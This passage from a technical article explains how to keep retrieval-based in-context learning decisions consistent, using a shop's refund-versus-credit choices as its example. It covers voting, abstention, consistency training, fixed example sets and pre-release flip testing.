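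Voting helps least when example sets are split almost evenly between answers. If 55% of sets lead to A, taking the majority answer from five sets raises agreement only from 50.5% to 51.7%. Voting also makes the wrong answer more frequent when most sets already lead to it. If only 40% of sets lead to the right answer, a majority vote over five sets returns it 32% of the time.

The table assumes independent votes, but sets that a retriever returns for the same query tend to overlap. Any two sets of three from the same five complaints share at least one case. When a new complaint enters the pool or a customer words a request differently, one close match can enter several sets and change their votes together. Suppose that half the time a single close match appears in all five sets and decides every vote, so the five runs count as only one vote. Overall, the vote then gives a refund 77% of the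 time, and votes from two separate retrievals agree 64% of the time instead of 73%. Five sets with no cases in common would avoid this, but would require the 15 closest complaints, and the last few might have little to do with broken jugs.

Voting can even reduce agreement between one day and the next. Suppose a third credit case replaces the most distant refund, leaving two refunds and three credits among the five closest complaints. The share of sets leading to a refund falls from 70% to 30%. Single runs before and after the change agree 42% of the time, while votes of five agree only 27% of the time. A vote matches its pool's majority more often than a single run does, so the outcome is more likely to change when the majority changes.

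Voting can greatly improve accuracy. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit, V and colleagues, 2025) tested self-consistency, in which the model samples several answers and takes the most common one, with GPT-3.5-turbo. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, this raised accuracy with the five most similar examples from 53.1% to 80.2%. On four other datasets, the gain was between 1.8 and 9.8 points. Because all the answers in each vote used the same example set, this method reduces the model's own randomness but doesn't average out differences between example sets.

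### Voting before the model sees the examples

Voting on the stored labels takes less computation. Spaeh, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning* for an assistant that answers questions about company invoices and orders. When the assistant can't answer a question, the system suggests a similar one that it can. It bases the suggestion on retrieved past questions, each labelled as answerable or not, with an explanation for the label.

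A language model assigns these labels after seeing how the assistant handled each question. Both the assistant and the labelling model can make mistakes, so nearly identical questions sometimes receive opposite labels. The system groups close duplicates and keeps a count for each group. Each further question with the same label adds one to the count, and each with the opposite label subtracts one. The prompt can then include one question from each group with the majority label, and it omits groups that are evenly split.

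This requires no extra call to the model that writes the suggestions. On three datasets of about 2,000 to 2,800 questions each, retrieved examples led to more answerable suggestions than a fixed set did. But Spaeh and colleagues did not test the system without the vote, so the improvement may come from retrieval alone.

In the shop, such a vote would turn three refunds and two credits for cracked jugs into a single refund example. It would also stop a batch of near-identical complaints from filling the prompt. But it would delay warranted changes. After a policy change, older refunds would outnumber the first credit decisions, which might not reach the model for weeks. The shop could prevent this by counting only decisions made under the current policy.

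### Abstaining when the answer flips

When a model's answers disagree, a system can pass the case to a person instead of taking a vote. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced an early method of this kind, SenSel, in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*. SenSel changes the instruction or shuffles the examples, then measures how often the answer differs from the original. If this share, called the sensitivity, exceeds a chosen limit, the system gives no answer.

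The method relies on a link between sensitivity and error. In tests of two small models on ten classification datasets, answers that changed more often were more likely to be wrong. For GPT-J, the correlation between accuracy and sensitivity to example order averaged −0.40, ranging from −0.09 to −0.82 across datasets. This correlation doesn't show that instability causes errors, and it is too weak to justify treating every stable answer as correct.

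Chen and colleagues had to correct for label bias before they could see the link clearly, because a model that answers "positive" to almost everything looks very stable, even when it is wrong. Measured sensitivity roughly doubled after the correction.

The study compared SenSel with abstaining when the model's highest answer probability is low. It measured the F1 score, which combines missed and false positives, averaged over different shares of questions answered. SenSel scored 4.1 and 5.0 points higher for the two models when it varied human-written instructions, and 3.0 and 1.4 points higher when it only shuffled the examples. SenSel did better on tasks where answers changed a lot, and the probability method did better on tasks where they were stable. The study did not replace the examples themselves, as a change in retrieval would.

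Abstention can create a lot of work for staff. Suppose the shop tries five independent example sets and answers only if all five lead to the same choice. If 70% of sets lead to a refund, it would pass 83% of such complaints to staff. Even when 98% of sets lead to the same choice, it would pass on 10%. If only four of the five sets had to lead to the same choice, these figures would fall to 44% and 0.4%.

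When a choice has no correct answer, the reason to abstain is fairness rather than accuracy. If small differences in the retrieved examples would decide between a refund and credit, the model can pass the choice to a person, who can give a reason and apply it to the next customer too. The person's decision is also a better example to store than the model's nearly random one.

### Training for agreement

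Training can make a model more consistent without any extra calls later. Con-RAG, the method proposed in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards*, does this for reworded questions. Each wording retrieves its own documents, and the model writes several answers to it. An answer earns a higher reward the more closely it matches the answers to the other wordings. For the j-th answer to wording i, written o_ij, the reward is

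$$r_{ij}=\frac{1}{(n-1)g}\sum_{u\ne i}\sum_{m=1}^{g}\text{sim}(o_{ij},o_{um})$$

Here n is the number of wordings, g is the number of answers per wording, and sim measures the overlap in words. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers with above-average rewards. With six wordings and four answers to each, every answer has 20 possible comparisons. The researchers used three of these, chosen at random, to save time.

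They trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on each of six datasets. For the first four, the reward also included answer accuracy. For the last two, which have long answers, the model received no reference answers. A language model judged consistency on all six datasets and accuracy on the last two.

| Dataset | Consistency before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8 → 91.3 | 56% → 77% |
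| HotpotQA | 62.5 → 73.6 | 37% → 45% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 65.5 → 77.8 | 28% → 39% |
| MuSiQue | 48.2 → 72.3 | 8% → 23% |
| ELI5 | 62.8 → 72.7 | 74% → 78% |
| Natural Questions | 53.2 → 59.3 | 61% → 59% |

Rewarding agreement alone produced some of these gains. When the researchers trained a smaller Qwen model on TriviaQA with only this reward, consistency rose from 73.0 to 79.0 and accuracy from 42.0% to 51.5%. Rewarding accuracy as well raised consistency to 81.8 and accuracy to 60.0%. Training for agreement may improve accuracy because correct answers recur across wordings more often than invented ones.

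Con-RAG improved consistency most when the retrieved documents differed most. On the Natural Questions items with the least overlap between retrieved sets, consistency rose from 41.5 to 55.2, while on those with the most overlap it rose from 64.9 to 67.5. This is encouraging for systems whose retrieval often changes, but 55.2 is still well below the 74.8 the trained model reached on the same low-overlap items when every wording of a question received identical documents.

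Most of the resources are needed at the start. The researchers used eight A100 graphics processors and needed full access to the model's weights, which providers of commercial models rarely give. A model trained only for agreement may also learn to repeat a vague or wrong answer. To discourage this on the long answers, the researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

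Applying the method to retrieved examples would require more care, because changing the examples may justify a different answer, while rewording the question should not. Even when the researchers only paraphrased HotpotQA questions, accuracy fell from 37.0% on the originals to 27.4% if they generated the paraphrases without specifying the required answer, because some paraphrases asked something else. When they specified the answer, accuracy was 36.4%. With examples, a trainer should reward agreement only between sets that support the same choice. Otherwise, the model could earn the full reward by ignoring its examples.

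Another kind of training removes the effect of order. In *Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2025) trained a network to convert each example into an adapter, a small set of changes to the model's weights. The system adds the adapters together and gives the model only the query. Since a sum is the same in any order, shuffling the examples cannot change the answer, though replacing an example still can. The system also loses any information carried by the order, such as which decision is newest, unless the adapters encode it separately. The method requires access to the model's weights.

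### Fixed, diverse and balanced example sets

If every query comes with the same examples, retrieval cannot cause a flip, which leaves only the model's own randomness as a cause. The operator can also choose the set carefully and test it once. The provider can store the processed examples and reuse them, which reduces the cost of each call.

A good fixed set can be at least as accurate as retrieval. CASE, a search method developed by Purohit and colleagues, tests sets of five examples on 20 validation questions, uses the scores to estimate which other sets look promising, and tests those next. The table shows GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on five reasoning tasks with CASE's best set, a random fixed set and two kinds of retrieval. Diverse retrieval looks for examples that are similar to the query but not to each other.

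| Task | Random fixed set | Tuned fixed set | Most similar | Diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.8% | 79.9% | 53.1% | 54.4% |
| AquaRat | 49.8% | 54.7% | 52.8% | 51.2% |
| TabMWP | 55.9% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 77.3% |
| FinQA | 53.7% | 59.7% | 52.7% | 49.9% |
| StrategyQA | 81.0% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 82.9% |

The tuned set was the most accurate on every task. The search took 480 model calls for GSM8K and 1,420 for TabMWP, which a busy system would soon make up for. Diversity made little difference to accuracy, raising it slightly on two tasks and lowering it on three. The study did not measure whether diversity made individual answers more stable.

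These tasks mostly require a method of reasoning, which a few good examples can demonstrate for every question. Refund decisions also depend on precedent and current policy. A fixed set could show Dana's $50 threshold with a kettle, a toaster and two mixers, but it wouldn't reflect a change in her practice until somebody replaced an example. A fixed set can also be biased. If it makes the assistant too generous with refunds, the same error will affect every customer and won't show up as flips. Putting the whole pool in the prompt would keep the examples current, but long prompts cost more and, as the many-shot results showed, the order of examples can still matter.

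A compromise is to keep several tuned sets and let the retriever choose among them. Purohit and colleagues did this with ten sets per task and voting over sampled answers, and scored 87.5% on GSM8K, compared with 80.2% for similarity retrieval with the same kind of voting. Limiting the choice to ten sets also makes testing much easier. A pool of 1,000 cases contains about 8 trillion possible sets of five, ignoring order. With ten sets, a tester can run every test query with each set and measure how often the sets lead to different choices.

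Balanced retrieval instead picks the same number of examples for each option, such as the two closest refunds and the two closest credits. The split stays even as new cases arrive, so a model has no majority to follow. But, as with PersonaJudge, the balance hides how common each decision is. If staff grant refunds for nearly all cracked jugs, a prompt with two refunds and two credits makes the choice look closer than the record supports. The retriever might also have to include credit cases that barely resemble the complaint.

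### Stability is not enough

A model that ignores its examples is perfectly stable, so testers need two kinds of comparison. The first replaces one example set with another that contains the same reasons for a choice, as when both sets fit Dana's $50 rule. The second replaces it with a set that supports the opposite choice, such as decisions by an owner who gives credit only for expensive goods.

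Let F_same be the share of queries on which the choice flips in the first comparison, and F_diff the share in the second. A simple measure of useful responsiveness is the difference:

$$U=F_{\text{diff}}-F_{\text{same}}$$

| Model's behaviour with two options | F_same | F_diff | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its examples | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always follows the reasons | 0% | 100% | 1 |

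The tester also has to check the direction of the flips, because a model that always did the opposite of what its examples supported would score 1 as well.

A tuned fixed set of examples would bring F_same to zero apart from randomness, but a live system that always used it could never respond to new reasons in the pool. Stating the current rule may lower F_same without that loss, as long as somebody keeps the rule up to date.

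### A test before each release

Suppose the shop wants to know whether it can safely update its pool. It starts with a fixed set of 10,000 past complaints and keeps their exact wording so that results are comparable between releases. For each test complaint, it hides the stored copy from the retriever. Otherwise, the retriever would return that copy with its decision attached, and the model could copy the answer.

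The shop then runs the retriever on the old and new pools and logs every example set, including the full text, order, similarity scores, recorded decisions and dates. This step needs no calls to the language model. If the examples and their order are the same before and after the update, the prompt is identical and any difference in the answer is random. Suppose the sets differ for 400 of the 10,000 complaints. The shop can run only those, twice each with the old set and twice with the new one, for 1,600 calls. A new model or instruction would affect every prompt, so the shop would have to sample from all 10,000 complaints.

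If both runs with the old set give one choice and both runs with the new set give the other, the shop should repeat that complaint, perhaps ten more times with each set, because randomness alone can produce this pattern. It would occur one time in eight if the model were equally likely to make either choice with both sets, and about 1.6% of the time if it chose a refund in 90% of runs with both. This two-run filter can also miss real changes in probability, so the agreement rates described earlier are better for estimating the total effect.

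Someone then has to read the logged examples for each lasting flip and decide whether the flip was warranted. Suppose 12 flips remain, and seven follow a new policy while five come from batches of near-duplicates. If the test complaints are typical and the shop makes 10,000 decisions a day, about five customers a day would get a different outcome for no good reason.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm and on how easily the shop can undo it. A choice between two equally good couriers needs no limit. For refunds and credit, the shop might accept 0.1% if customers can easily ask for a review. A system that advises on medical treatment should have a much stricter limit, and its operator might have a person review every changed decision before release.

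The limit also determines how large the test has to be. If a tester finds no unwarranted flips in N randomly chosen queries, the true rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 queries, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Both tests need more queries if any unwarranted flips turn up. Strict limits take fewer tests if the tester compares the retrieved sets first and tests only the queries whose examples changed. If 4% of queries receive different examples, 300 tests of those queries without an unwarranted flip would put the rate caused by the update below about 0.04% of all queries.

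The release test should also require the assistant to change its choice in a minimum number of cases where a change is warranted. After switching from refunds to credit for goods broken in transit, the shop could add 100 complaints that the new policy clearly covers to the test and require the assistant to grant credit on at least 95. If it still grants refunds on 30, the shop should hold back the update, even if the rest of the test showed few unwarranted changes.
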